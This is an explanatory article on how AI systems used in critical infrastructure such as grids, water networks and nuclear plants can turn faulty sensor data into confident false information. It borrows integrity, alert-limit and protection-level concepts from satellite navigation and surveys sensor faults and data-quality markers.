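# How AI systems in critical infrastructure turn unreliable signals into confident false information

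## Where AI systems inform the operation of infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would endanger people or seriously disrupt a society: power, water, transport, health care, telecommunications and emergency services. Definitions vary. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a structured review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, also includes financial services. It emphasizes that these systems have old equipment, complex dependence on one another and little tolerance for failure. Operators can rarely observe the systems directly. They cannot see the current in a distant power line or a water main under the street, so they rely on screens that show information from instruments and software, and some of that software is now AI.

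Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used for work such as email and invoices. AI is not new in either. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) traces some uses, such as scanning security logs for anomalies, back to the 1990s. As of October 2024, it found no explicit example of generative AI in OT, partly because operators feared causing errors in critical equipment. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA and Australia's ACSC, published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025).

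Two kinds of AI matter most in that guidance. A predictive model learns from past data how inputs relate to an outcome, and returns a number, such as tomorrow's demand, or a category, such as "bearing likely to fail". A large language model learns patterns in text and other media, then takes requests and generates responses in ordinary language. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

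### The Purdue levels

CISA uses the Purdue model to show where each kind belongs. The model is a long-established way of drawing an industrial network as a stack, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the head office at the top.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
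| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process, including operators' screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
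| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the operator has exported from the OT network. The table lists "established and potential" uses, so it doesn't show how many waterworks run a model at level 2, or whether any do.

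A single reading can pass through every layer of a control system. In this example, the pumping station and the numbers are invented, but the route is ordinary. When the pressure in a water main is 5 bar, a sensor's transmitter sends a current of 12 milliamperes, the midpoint of the usual 4 to 20 range, which on this instrument represents 0 to 10 bar. A controller at the pumping station converts the current back to 5.0 bar, compares that with its target and adjusts the pump's speed without a human taking part. Every few seconds, a supervisory system reads the latest value from the controller, adds a time and a code for the reading's quality, and displays it on an operator's screen. A database called the historian stores a copy, often only when the value has changed by more than a set amount.

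So far the number on the screen is still recognisably a measurement. Then a predictive model at level 3 takes the last day of pressures and flows from the historian and estimates, for example, a 4% chance of a burst in Zone 7 tonight. The utility sends the estimate to its business network, where a language model combines it with open work orders and writes a line for the shift supervisor: "Zone 7 is stable, with no sign of a leak." That line no longer includes the current, the time, the quality code or the 4%.

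CISA advises operators to push data out of the operational technology (OT) network over a one-way link, and not to give an AI system a standing connection into it. This is good advice, because a faulty or hijacked model outside the network then cannot send commands to a pump. But the model can still give false information to a supervisor who can.

### The informing role

The Purdue level of a piece of software tells us where it runs, but not what its output is for. A small model in a level 1 controller may shift load without anyone watching, while a much larger model at level 3 may only write alerts. AI systems therefore also need to be classified by the role they play.

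In the informing role, an AI system supplies estimates, forecasts, alerts, summaries or explanations, and a person or another system decides what to do. For example, a system informs when it reports that pressure in zone 7 has fallen by 0.4 bar since midnight and that this fits a leak. It recommends when it suggests closing valve 12, decides when it chooses to close the valve and leaves people at most a chance to object, and acts when it closes the valve.

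The standard academic version of this ladder comes from human-factors research. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Informing covers the first two. Recommending and deciding both belong to the third, at a lower and a higher degree of automation, and acting is the fourth. Each class can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A control room can therefore automate nearly all of its analysis and still leave every choice to people, who may not have examined any of the data themselves.

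Medical regulators make finer distinctions about how software's information is used, because how closely they examine a product can depend on them. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, describes three uses. Software may treat or diagnose, it may "drive" clinical management by aiding a diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or picking up early signs of disease, or it may "inform" clinical management, which implies that its information "will not trigger an immediate or near term action". The document combines these uses with the seriousness of the patient's condition to get four categories of impact, with IV the highest. For a patient in a critical condition, software that informs falls in category II, software that drives in III, and software that treats or diagnoses in IV. If the condition is not serious, software that informs or drives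 falls in category I.

This is a narrower idea of informing than the one above. An alert about early signs of a failing transformer leaves the decision to a person, so it belongs to the informing role, but its medical equivalent would count as driving. The narrow definition depends on how soon somebody acts, while the broad one depends on who decides. The broad definition is more useful for tracing false information because it includes alerts that people act on within minutes, the kind whose errors do damage. The medical scheme is still right that informing can carry different levels of risk. IMDRF's later *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) states that software on its own may pose no physical hazard, yet "delayed, inappropriate, or erroneous information" can harm people through what others do with it.

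### What operators run in 2026

Diablo Canyon, on California's central coast, is the state's last operating nuclear power plant. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), uses a document-search tool there called Neutron, made by the startup Atomic Canyon. PG&E's announcement, reprinted by BenitoLink as *PG&E launches generative AI solution for nuclear energy sector at Diablo Canyon*, called it the first on-site generative AI deployment at a US nuclear plant. PG&E's chief risk officer, Maureen Zawalick, said in Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026) that the plant has over 9,000 operating and maintenance procedures, and its records are spread across six separate systems. PG&E introduced the tool in phases from July 2025, and by that autumn all 1,300 workers had access. Zawalick said a team of twelve would once have needed about 180 days to collect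 the documents for an investigation into a safety valve, and a team of the same size could do it within 40 days using Neutron.

That saving is striking, but the figure measures only speed and comes from the company that bought the tool. There is no matching figure for missed documents or wrong summaries. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described a tool meant only to help workers navigate technical reports and regulations, though it also found lawmakers and AI experts who wanted more guardrails in case its use spread. It has spread in one sense. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, Atomic Canyon now offers an assistant that covers the industry's collective records, while Neutron handles a station's own procedures and maintenance history. Neither tool needs direct control of equipment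 to affect a plant's operation, because a worker may act on a wrong summary of a procedure.

The California Independent System Operator (ISO), which runs a large electricity grid, is piloting an assistant closer to the control room. The tool, Genie, uses a language model and comes from the software company OATI. It helps staff check requests from owners of power lines and generators to take equipment out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, an account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two of the ISO's own technology leaders, compares this job to airport security, where every entry needs checking because a single error can have serious consequences. When an operator asks which requests could limit a certain transmission path tomorrow, the software retrieves relevant records and procedures, and the language model writes an answer that refers back to them.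 The ISO also wants Genie to flag anomalies in new requests and recommend next steps, which goes beyond informing operators, although they "will retain final decision authority".

Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that in July 2025 grid operators were testing Genie's four agents one at a time, before anyone combined them, because AI systems can hallucinate, meaning produce plausible output that is false or unsupported by the input. A year later, OATI's product page, *AI Genie*, quoted an ISO employee praising how the tool simplifies extracting "the information we need operationally". This testimonial is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, but better evidence that people want it for information. The same page offers an "Autonomy Agent" beside an "Advisor Agent", so a customer can switch from one to the other without changing supplier.

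Staff also use AI unofficially. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between December 2025 and April 2026, with leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. At 26 of them, interviewees reported that staff used public generative AI tools without approval, and some put the share of staff at 80 or 90%. None of the unapproved use the study found was safety-critical or involved AI agents; staff typed questions and read answers. However, the interviewees were mostly senior people describing what they knew of, and the paper acknowledges that the study may have missed local frontline practices. A technician can use a phone to ask a chatbot about a level 1 controller, regardless of what the Purdue table shows for language models.

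### Hard cases

Formally, an alarm that gives an operator five seconds to respond still informs, because a person presses the button. Under the medical forum's 2014 definition it does not, because it triggers immediate action. The forum worried that time pressure in critical conditions could affect a user's ability to reflect on the output. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) takes a similar position. Software that helps clinicians can escape regulation as a device only if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm commentary, notes that the agency now treats time-critical use as a reason why such review may be impossible, without defining "time critical". In one of the agency's examples,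 a program that predicts a patient's risk of some future cardiovascular event can qualify for lenient treatment, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

Control room operators rarely have twenty-four hours to check a reading. An alarm that leaves them five seconds to respond still seems best classed as informing the operation, since what can fail is a piece of information. But the operator probably shouldn't count as a check on that alarm, because nobody can both verify a reading and respond to it in five seconds.

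A summary creates a different problem when it becomes the operator's only view. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant from a US national laboratory that combines language models with grid simulations. It is intended to help operators handle floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and to reduce the number of displays in the control room. No one can read alarms that fast, so the case for a summary is strong. But if the summary replaces the alarm list, the operator makes decisions only about the events it includes. IMDRF's 2025 document uses the label "conditionally autonomous" for software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends only the abnormal ones to a clinician. By that standard, an alarm summary informs the operator about the events it includes but makes a decision about everything it leaves out. Keeping the full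 list available moves the tool back towards informing, provided operators have not come to rely on the summary so heavily that they no longer open the list.

In the last hard case, no person reads the model's output. A model forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, and a scheduling program uses the forecast to commit power stations to run. The forecasting model still informs under the definition, which allows "another system" to do the deciding. IMDRF's 2025 scheme would call the output autonomous, also correctly, because it affects the next action without any user stepping in. Together, the model and the scheduler decide, and if the schedule goes out as instructions, they also act. An assessment of the forecasting model alone would miss this. CISA holds that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, and it urges caution with any AI that directly influences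 control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice.

At the California ISO, staff currently check maintenance requests before they reach the downstream systems, where market operations and reliability studies use them. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that requests could technically go straight into those systems, but that skipping validation can put reliability at risk. Genie would take over part of the checking. If it passes a bad request as normal, the operator with final authority has one less reason to look at the request before it enters the downstream systems.

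## What it means for information to have integrity

If Genie passes a bad maintenance request as normal, the request may still be exactly what the power line's owner sent, with no tampering and nothing wrong on any security check. Security specialists and navigation engineers mean different things by "integrity", so a specialist could fairly say that the data have it and an engineer that the system lacks it.

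### Two meanings of integrity

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*. Most come from computer security, and the most common is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Another definition, from positioning, navigation and timing, is how far users can rely on the information being correct, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it.

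Security writers know that their sense of integrity is the narrower one. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, explains that data integrity concerns the constancy of data values, not the information they represent. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* reproduces the same caveat from a 2007 security standard for industrial control systems. Shirey gives the information a separate entry, "correctness integrity", and advises writers to define that term because few people know it. Work on AI has mostly adopted the security sense. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use the term to mean that AI systems are free from secret or unauthorized modifications, such as hidden backdoors.

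Data can pass the security test and still be false. *2016 UTC offset anomaly impact* reports that on 25 and 26 January 2016, several GPS satellites spent hours broadcasting faulty data about the offset between GPS time and UTC, the world's civil time standard. GPS World's *Air Force determines cause of GPS timing issue* put the error at 13 microseconds, beyond the design specification, and reported that the Air Force had ruled out jamming and spoofing. The fault was in the ground software. The satellites were real and under their rightful operator's control, and receivers got the wrong value exactly as it was sent.

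An AI system can do the same. Suppose the pressure sensor in Zone 7 sticks at 5.0 bar shortly before the main bursts. The reading reaches the model unaltered, nobody has changed the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and the model writes that Zone 7 is stable. Integrity in the security sense holds at every step, but integrity in the navigation sense fails because the statement is false and carries no warning.

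Information integrity, in the navigation sense, is how much people can trust information to be correct within a stated tolerance, or to come with a timely warning when it is not. Tampering is one of several causes of error. A supervisor who sends the repair crew home makes the same mistake whether a hacker or a corroded contact produced the 5.0.

### The navigation definitions

Aviation quantifies this idea. *Integrity* (2011), an article in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's navigation encyclopedia, defines the alert limit as the "error tolerance not to be exceeded without issuing an alert". The time to alert is the longest time allowed between the system going out of tolerance and the equipment giving the alert.

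The alert limit and the time to alert both depend on what the aircraft is doing. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) lists the requirements of the UN's civil aviation agency. For one kind of en-route flight, the horizontal alert limit is four nautical miles and the time to alert is five minutes. For a Category I approach, which guides an aircraft close to the runway in poor visibility, the vertical limit is 10 to 15 metres and the time is six seconds. A signal error that is acceptable while cruising can therefore be deadly during landing.

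The pilot never knows the actual position error, because the receiver could subtract any error it could compute. Instead, the receiver computes a protection level, a statistical bound chosen so that the probability of the true error exceeding it is no greater than the target integrity risk. When the protection level is above the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable for that operation, even if the position is exactly right.

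Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit with no alert within the allowed time:

integrity risk = P(|estimate − truth| > alert limit, and no alert within the time to alert)

This definition follows Stanford WADGPS Lab's *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics*, a 1999 page on the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), the US system that corrects GPS signals and broadcasts bounds on the remaining errors. Navipedia leaves the alert out of its basic definition for simplicity and adds it later. It's better to include the alert from the start, because otherwise a system that warned of every large error would score no better than one that warned of none.

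Information is misleading when the system counts as available and the error exceeds the protection level but not the alert limit. If the error also exceeds the alert limit, the information is hazardously misleading. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) instead applies "hazardously misleading" to any error above the protection level. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (Pullen, Walter and Enge) points out that a designer can use this broader definition without knowing what the user is doing. For infrastructure, the two-category version is more informative because an error just past its stated bound shows that the bound is wrong, and an operator would want to know that before an error gets large enough to hurt somebody.

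### The Stanford diagram

The Stanford diagram plots a receiver's true error on the horizontal axis and its protection level on the vertical axis. Engineers put the receiver at a spot whose position surveyors have already measured, so they know the true error, and they plot a point every second. The examples below assume an alert limit of 50 metres.

| Protection level | True error | Region |
|---|---|---|
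| 20 m | 5 m | Normal operation |
| 60 m | 5 m | Unavailable, although the position is good |
| 20 m | 30 m | Misleading information |
| 20 m | 55 m | Hazardously misleading information |
| 60 m | 70 m | Unavailable; the bound has failed, but the user has had a warning |

A diagonal line marks where error equals the protection level. The bound holds for points above the line and fails for points below it. A point barely above the line is a near miss, so the chart is useful even on days when the bound never fails.

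A chart that shows no failures can still make a system look better than it is. The usual chart uses all the satellites in view, so good signals can cancel out a bad one, but a user behind a hill may have lost some of the good ones. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) therefore plots every usable combination of satellites at every second. One day's data gave 17,285,279 combinations. A test version of EGNOS, Europe's counterpart to WAAS, had 99.99% availability and looked better than the real EGNOS signal on the usual chart, but the real signal did better on the chart of all combinations.

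### How receivers test redundant signals

A satellite navigation receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With only four satellites, some position will fit the measurements perfectly even if one is wrong. With a fifth, the receiver can check whether the measurements are consistent, and with a sixth it can often identify which one to drop. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

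The receiver first finds the position that best fits all the measurements. It then calculates what each measurement should have been at that position and subtracts this from the actual measurement. If the sum of the squares of these differences, called residuals, exceeds a threshold, the receiver raises an alarm.

For a simpler example, suppose three pressure gauges on the same pipe read 5.0, 5.0 and 3.8 bar, and each normally has random errors of about 0.1 bar. The best estimate is the average, 4.6 bar, which leaves residuals of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. Dividing each residual by 0.1, squaring the results and adding them gives 96. Healthy gauges would exceed 13.8 only once in a thousand checks, so something is clearly broken. But if a technician calibrated all three gauges against the same faulty reference, they could all read 3.8 bar when the true pressure is 5.0. The residuals would then be zero,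 so the test would pass even though the estimate was wrong by 1.2 bar.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, give the general form of this blind spot. They write the measurements as z = Hx + v + f, where x is the unknown state, H describes how the state produces measurements, v is ordinary noise and f is the fault. The residual is then

r = (I − HH†)(v + f)

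where I is the identity matrix and H† is the matrix that turns measurements into the best-fitting estimate. Any part of the fault that looks exactly like a change in the state disappears from r and goes straight into the estimate. With no fault present, the squared length of r follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each spare measurement, and engineers use this to set the threshold.

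The protection level has to allow for faults that the test misses. In the same paper it is

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

Here g is the largest ratio of the error a fault causes to the residual it leaves. λ is the size of fault, measured by its residual, that the test would miss exactly as often as the risk budget allows. The last term covers ordinary noise, which can mislead a pilot even when every component is working. In that term, σ is the standard deviation of the estimate, and k is the number of standard deviations the budget requires. For vertical guidance on a WAAS-type approach, Roturier and colleagues derive a k of 5.33, because normally distributed noise exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million samples.

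Redundancy helped during a GPS timing fault in January 2016. Chronos Technology (2016) measured a time error of 13.7 microseconds, found that some receivers were unaffected, and credited a timing version of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) with mitigating the fault.

### Accuracy, availability, calibration and robustness

Two hypothetical pressure monitors, A and B, have an alert limit of 0.5 bar. Over 1,000 readings, each is off by 0.05 bar 990 times and by 2 bar ten times, so the average error is about 0.07 bar for both. Monitor A raises an alarm on its ten bad readings, while B shows them like any others. The monitors are equally accurate, but only B's bad readings are hazardously misleading.

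A is usable 99% of the time and B 100% of the time, so a buyer who compares average error and availability will choose B, the wrong monitor. Availability still matters, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every reading would never mislead anyone but would be unusable. Aviation therefore specifies integrity, availability and continuity, which is the ability to finish an operation without an alarm.

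A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose B attaches "99% confident" to every reading and is right 990 times in 1,000. Its calibration is perfect, but the ten bad readings look exactly like the good ones. Good calibration helps an operator judge whether B is fit for a task. But it describes a whole batch of statements, so a supervisor who has to act on a single reading can't use it to tell whether that reading is right.

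Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when inputs are noisy or unusual. It reduces the number of errors, whereas integrity concerns whether the remaining errors come with a warning. A fragile model that reliably raises an alarm when its input degrades can have more integrity than a robust one that rarely fails but gives no warning when it does.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to integrity. Navipedia notes that civil aviation usually measures accuracy at the 95th percentile of errors, while integrity requirements fall between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. An operator can use a test set of 500 questions to estimate 95th-percentile accuracy, but 500 questions are far too few to show that a system meets an integrity requirement.

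### Alert limits for AI output

The definitions transfer easily when a model returns a number. A grid operator who keeps 800 megawatts in reserve could set a demand forecast's alert limit below 800 and base the time to alert on how long a spare power station takes to start.

Error is harder to measure in a sentence such as "Zone 7 is stable, with no sign of a leak", because there is no standard unit for how far a sentence is from the truth. One option is to turn the sentence back into quantities. If "stable" means that pressure has moved by less than 0.2 bar since midnight, the claim has a measurable error again. The other option is to define the alert limit by what the reader would do. A summary that gives the wrong street for a healthy valve may not affect the reader's decisions, but one that leaves out a burst would. On this view, a sentence exceeds the alert limit when it is wrong enough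 to lead a competent operator to a harmful decision, and the time to alert runs out when the operator acts.

A diagnosis works the same way. Mistaking one mild virus for another leads to the same advice, so the error is within the limit. Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is outside any limit, and a correction the next morning comes too late to count as an alert. Listing which confusions matter for which patients is tedious but possible. A single cut-off is cruder for diagnosis than for navigation, and even in navigation, Pullen and colleagues object that it treats an error just above the alert limit as no less dangerous than one ten times the limit.

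So an alert limit for a sentence seems achievable. A protection level is much more difficult, because it needs a list of possible faults.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapted RAIM to an aircraft landing system's neural network, which marks points on a runway in a camera image, so that the software can detect and reject faulty outputs. Bruvik and colleagues then added protection levels. The four corners of a runway give eight pixel coordinates, two more than the six needed to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The two spare measurements are enough to monitor for a fault in one corner, but not in two at once.

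They say that without assumptions about the faults, the protection level is infinite, because some patterns of error can shift the estimate by any amount and leave no residual. So they assume that each corner fails independently and with the same probability, though they acknowledge that no calibrated fault statistics exist for such networks, as they do for satellites. The independence assumption is the weak point, because a single mistake can affect all four corners. If the network picked the wrong runway, one parallel to the right one and the same size, it would place the corners consistently and the residuals would stay small, as they did for the three gauges.

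Some statistical methods, such as conformal prediction, don't need a list of faults. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a range that contains the truth with a chosen frequency. That guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, so the method still assumes that no new kinds of sensor failure will occur.

### Lessons from certifying WAAS

In late 1999, doubts arose about WAAS's design and the plan for proving it safe. The US aviation regulator set up a panel of GPS and safety experts. Over two years, the panel changed several components that could not be shown to have the required integrity. Walter and colleagues call threat models the most important lesson and what the project had most lacked at the start.

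A threat model describes what a fault looks like, how large it can get and how likely it is. The WAAS list includes satellite clock errors, storms in the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere, which delays signals) and errors introduced by WAAS itself. It leaves out threats that are physically impossible or extremely improbable, since no system can guard against everything. An equivalent list for the Zone 7 summary might include a frozen sensor, an old record and a reading from the wrong zone. It would also need the probability that a language model drops the word "not", which would be hard to estimate.

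The panel also assumed that faults could be present just below the level its monitors could detect, whereas conventional systems outside aviation assume nothing is wrong until a check fails.

Losing one input can increase the effect of an error in another. In one of the chapter's simulated cases, a 25-metre error on one satellite shifts the computed height by just over 4 metres when the receiver uses all eight satellites in view. Without one other satellite, low on the horizon, the same error shifts the height by more than 50 metres. The protection level is then 48.6 metres, so with a limit of 50 metres the system still counts as available. Walter and colleagues examined 3,726 satellite arrangements and found that losing satellites changed at least one signal's influence by more than 40% in all but two. Similarly, a bad flow meter might barely affect a burst-prediction model until the pressure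 feed drops out, so a test with every input present would not reveal the danger.

WAAS must also meet its limit of about one failure in ten million approaches at the worst time and place where it is declared available. A lower failure rate on calm days cannot make up for a higher one during ionospheric storms. Engineers may average over a danger only if it is rare, unpredictable and unobservable, and only the first minutes of such a storm meet all three conditions. By the same logic, an alarm assistant such as eGridGPT has to meet its limit during a flood of alarms.

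This rule produces wide error bounds, and Pullen and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the WAAS lessons, argue that most users outside aviation don't need it. They examined the largest WAAS errors in each quarter from 2004 to 2010 and found that the protection levels at those moments were on average more than five times the errors. For users who accept average risk, they estimate that horizontal bounds of 15 to 20 metres could shrink to 6 to 8. They add that focusing on strange worst cases can draw effort away from likelier problems, such as several identical receivers failing together. Average risk seems a reasonable standard for an AI forecast that staff already compare with other sources, but the aviation rule is safer for a summary that has become the operator's only view.

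### How many trials a small failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs that chance to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p of one in ten million, n is about 30 million trials with no failures. A single failure raises n to about 47 million. An approach lasts around 150 seconds, so one receiver flying approaches without a break would need more than 140 years to complete 30 million.

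Measurements taken a second apart are usually not independent, because an error in one is usually still there in the next. The WAAS stations in the study by Pullen and colleagues collected about 4.25 billion samples, one per second per station. Allowing 30 to 150 seconds between independent samples, the researchers estimated that the data contained between 28 million and 140 million of them. Almost seven years of measurements across a continent-wide network may therefore provide as few as 28 million independent trials, and those trials mix easy conditions with hard ones.

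A model that wrote one summary a minute would need 57 years to finish. A thousand copies could finish in three weeks, but copies of one model reading about the same storm are likely to make the same mistake, so their results wouldn't be independent. Someone would also have to establish the true answer for every summary, and a substantial update to the model would require starting the count again. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, by contrast, takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which a utility could manage.

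Walter and colleagues write that nobody can truly know an error distribution at the level of one in ten million, and that the experts working on WAAS had to combine data and simulation with a physical understanding of each source of error. Engineers can describe how a pressure transmitter drifts, freezes or loses power, but they do not yet have that kind of understanding of a neural network that marks the corners of a runway, let alone one that writes sentences about a water main.

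## How signals go wrong before they reach a model

A pressure transmitter is a simple device that can fail in a limited number of ways. In most of them, it still outputs a number, usually a plausible one. The table lists the main faults in infrastructure readings, with made-up examples.

| Fault | What the data look like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings scatter around the true value | A water main at 5.0 bar gives readings of 4.9, 5.1 and 5.0 |
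| Bias | Every reading is off by the same amount | A technician mounts a reservoir's level gauge wrongly, and all its readings are 20 cm too high |
| Drift | The error grows slowly | Deposits build up on a chlorine sensor at a water works, and its readings sink a little every week |
| Stuck value | New readings keep arriving, all the same | Ice jams the wind gauge on a road bridge, which reports no wind through a gale |
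| Stale value | New readings stop, and the last one stays on display | An ambulance loses its radio link in a tunnel, and the dispatcher's map still shows it at the entrance |
| Unit or scale error | The number is right, but for a different unit | A flow meter sends litres per second to software that expects cubic metres per hour, so the flow looks 3.6 times too small |
| Missing data | A gap, or a zero that fills it | A phone mast loses its link, and the traffic database records zero calls |
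| Deliberate falsification | Whatever the falsifier chooses | Somebody alters a substation's readings so that an overloaded line looks normal |

Random noise is the least troublesome kind of signal error. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (Jovicic and Hug, 2020) traces it to imperfect measuring equipment and disturbances in communication channels. Averaging a hundred independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of ten. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the readings share, so a smooth series is not evidence that the values are right.

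Stuck and stale values look identical on a screen, but their timestamps differ. A stuck sensor keeps sending 5.0 bar with a new timestamp, while the timestamp on a stale value stops advancing. This difference can disappear in a historian that stores a reading only when it changes. A main at steady pressure, a stuck sensor and a dead link may then all leave one entry followed by nothing.

Unit errors can do physical damage even when every instrument works. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural power grid run by AI agents. In the worst case, an agent working from correct measurements made a unit or scale error in a message, which pushed the highest voltage to 1.067 times its nominal value, above the limit of 1.05.

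### Three causes of an odd reading

Suppose the pressure reading for Zone 7 falls from 5.0 to 4.6 bar. The main may be leaking, the transmitter may have started reading low, or software between the transmitter and the screen may have changed the number. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) argues that monitoring software should diagnose these causes together, because they look alike in a single reading but need different responses. Operators have to deal with a leak, and a technician has to fix a faulty transmitter. If the fault is in the data path, the link needs repair and any data that came through it is suspect. A wrong diagnosis can send a technician to a healthy sensor or lead an operator to dismiss a real burst as a glitch.

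The data path converts and scales numbers, but it is easy to overlook because people expect it only to copy them. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes defects that Klymenko corrected in Eclipse Milo, open-source software for industrial communication. The software converted some very large whole numbers wrongly and subtracted others wrongly, so a sound instrument could appear to give a false reading.

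Some faults are easy to trace to a cause. Growing scatter or a frozen value suggests the instrument. Isolated wild points, gaps, zeros and stretches that exactly repeat earlier readings suggest the data path. A step or a slow slope is much harder, and Klymenko uses a short model to show why:

received value = D(h(x) + b + n)

Here x is the true quantity, h is the way the instrument measures it, b is bias, n is noise, and D is whatever the data path does to the result. With a data path that works correctly and an instrument that measures x directly, a 0.4 bar fall in x produces the same series of readings as a 0.4 bar fall in b. No test on that series alone, whether a simple alarm or a neural network, can therefore tell a leak from a shifted sensor better than chance. If a model has only this channel and attributes the fall to the sensor, it can only be relying on how often sensors fail in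 general.

Information from outside the signal, such as the physical limits of the process, can reveal errors. If a tank's pumps can raise the water by at most 1 cm per second, a 30 cm jump in five seconds can't be a real change in the water level. This check catches large, sudden errors but not drift, which usually stays within what the process could do.

A second instrument can catch drift. Suppose the tank also has meters that measure how fast water enters and leaves. Adding up their readings gives the change in level that the gauge should show. If the gauge is drifting, the gap between the two grows in proportion to time. The accumulated noise from the flow meters grows only with the square root of time, so even a slow drift eventually stands out.

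Klymenko tested a set of classical detectors on 2,942 simulated events. With one channel, they detected 96.3% of events and classified the cause correctly for 91.2% of those. But they attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts they detected to the instrument, and classified 176 as process changes. With a second channel measuring the rate of change, they classified 198 of 213 drifts correctly, and overall accuracy on causes rose to 99.0%.

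The simulated figures probably overstate the method's performance, since Klymenko designed both the method and the benchmark. On recordings from a real water-circulation rig with the same kinds of fault added, detection fell to 80.8% and correct attribution to 84.5%. The detectors also raised 46 false alarms an hour on the rig's own labelled experiments, which Klymenko considers too many for unattended use. The finding about drift is much more certain than these percentages because it follows from the proof.

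### Quality markers

Devices can detect some of their own faults, and industrial protocols let them send a warning along with the value. OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial machines and software, attaches a status code to each value. Two bits of the code give its severity, which the OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* defines as follows:

| Bits | Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
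| 00 | Good | Software may use the value |
| 01 | Uncertain | The value may not suit some purposes |
| 10 | Bad | Software cannot use the value |
| 11 | Reserved | Software should treat the value as Bad |

The OPC Foundation's *7.11.5 StatusCode assigned to a value* requires receiving software to check at least the severity in a value's status code before using the value. Other bits in the code can give the reason for that severity.

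IEC 61850, a family of standards for electrical substations from the International Electrotechnical Commission, has more specific markers. It gives each reading a validity of good, questionable or invalid, plus flags that give the reason (IEC, 2020). "oldData" means no update has arrived within a set time. "badReference" means the reading may be wrong because a reference is out of calibration, as with the three pressure gauges that all read 3.8 bar. Other flags cover values outside a preset range, internal failures and switches that rapidly change state. Separate markers show that a value is a test, or that an operator has frozen it, for instance before switching off a device's power supply.

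These markers are useful, but a value with no warnings can still be wrong. Under the standard, "oldData" defaults to false when a device doesn't support the check. A message may also leave out markers that are unsupported or at their default. So the absence of an "oldData" warning can mean either that the value is fresh or that the device doesn't check its age. A device also can't flag a bias it can't detect, so the badly mounted reservoir gauge would send readings marked "good" for years.

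### How the markers get lost

A warning helps only if it stays attached to its value, and it can be lost in several places. The simplest is the conversion from one standard to another. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2013) maps the quality codes of seven power-industry standards and interfaces onto one another and documents the information that may be lost in conversion. The publication of such a document suggests that the problem occurs in practice.

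*CIM Issues #6736*, a technical report filed with UCAIug, a users' group for these standards, notes that the Common Information Model (CIM) lacked the IEC 61850 flags "inconsistent" and "inaccurate". CIM is a data model for control centres, so a substation could mark a reading as inaccurate and the control centre's model would have no field for the mark. The report proposed aligning the CIM and IEC 61850 definitions.

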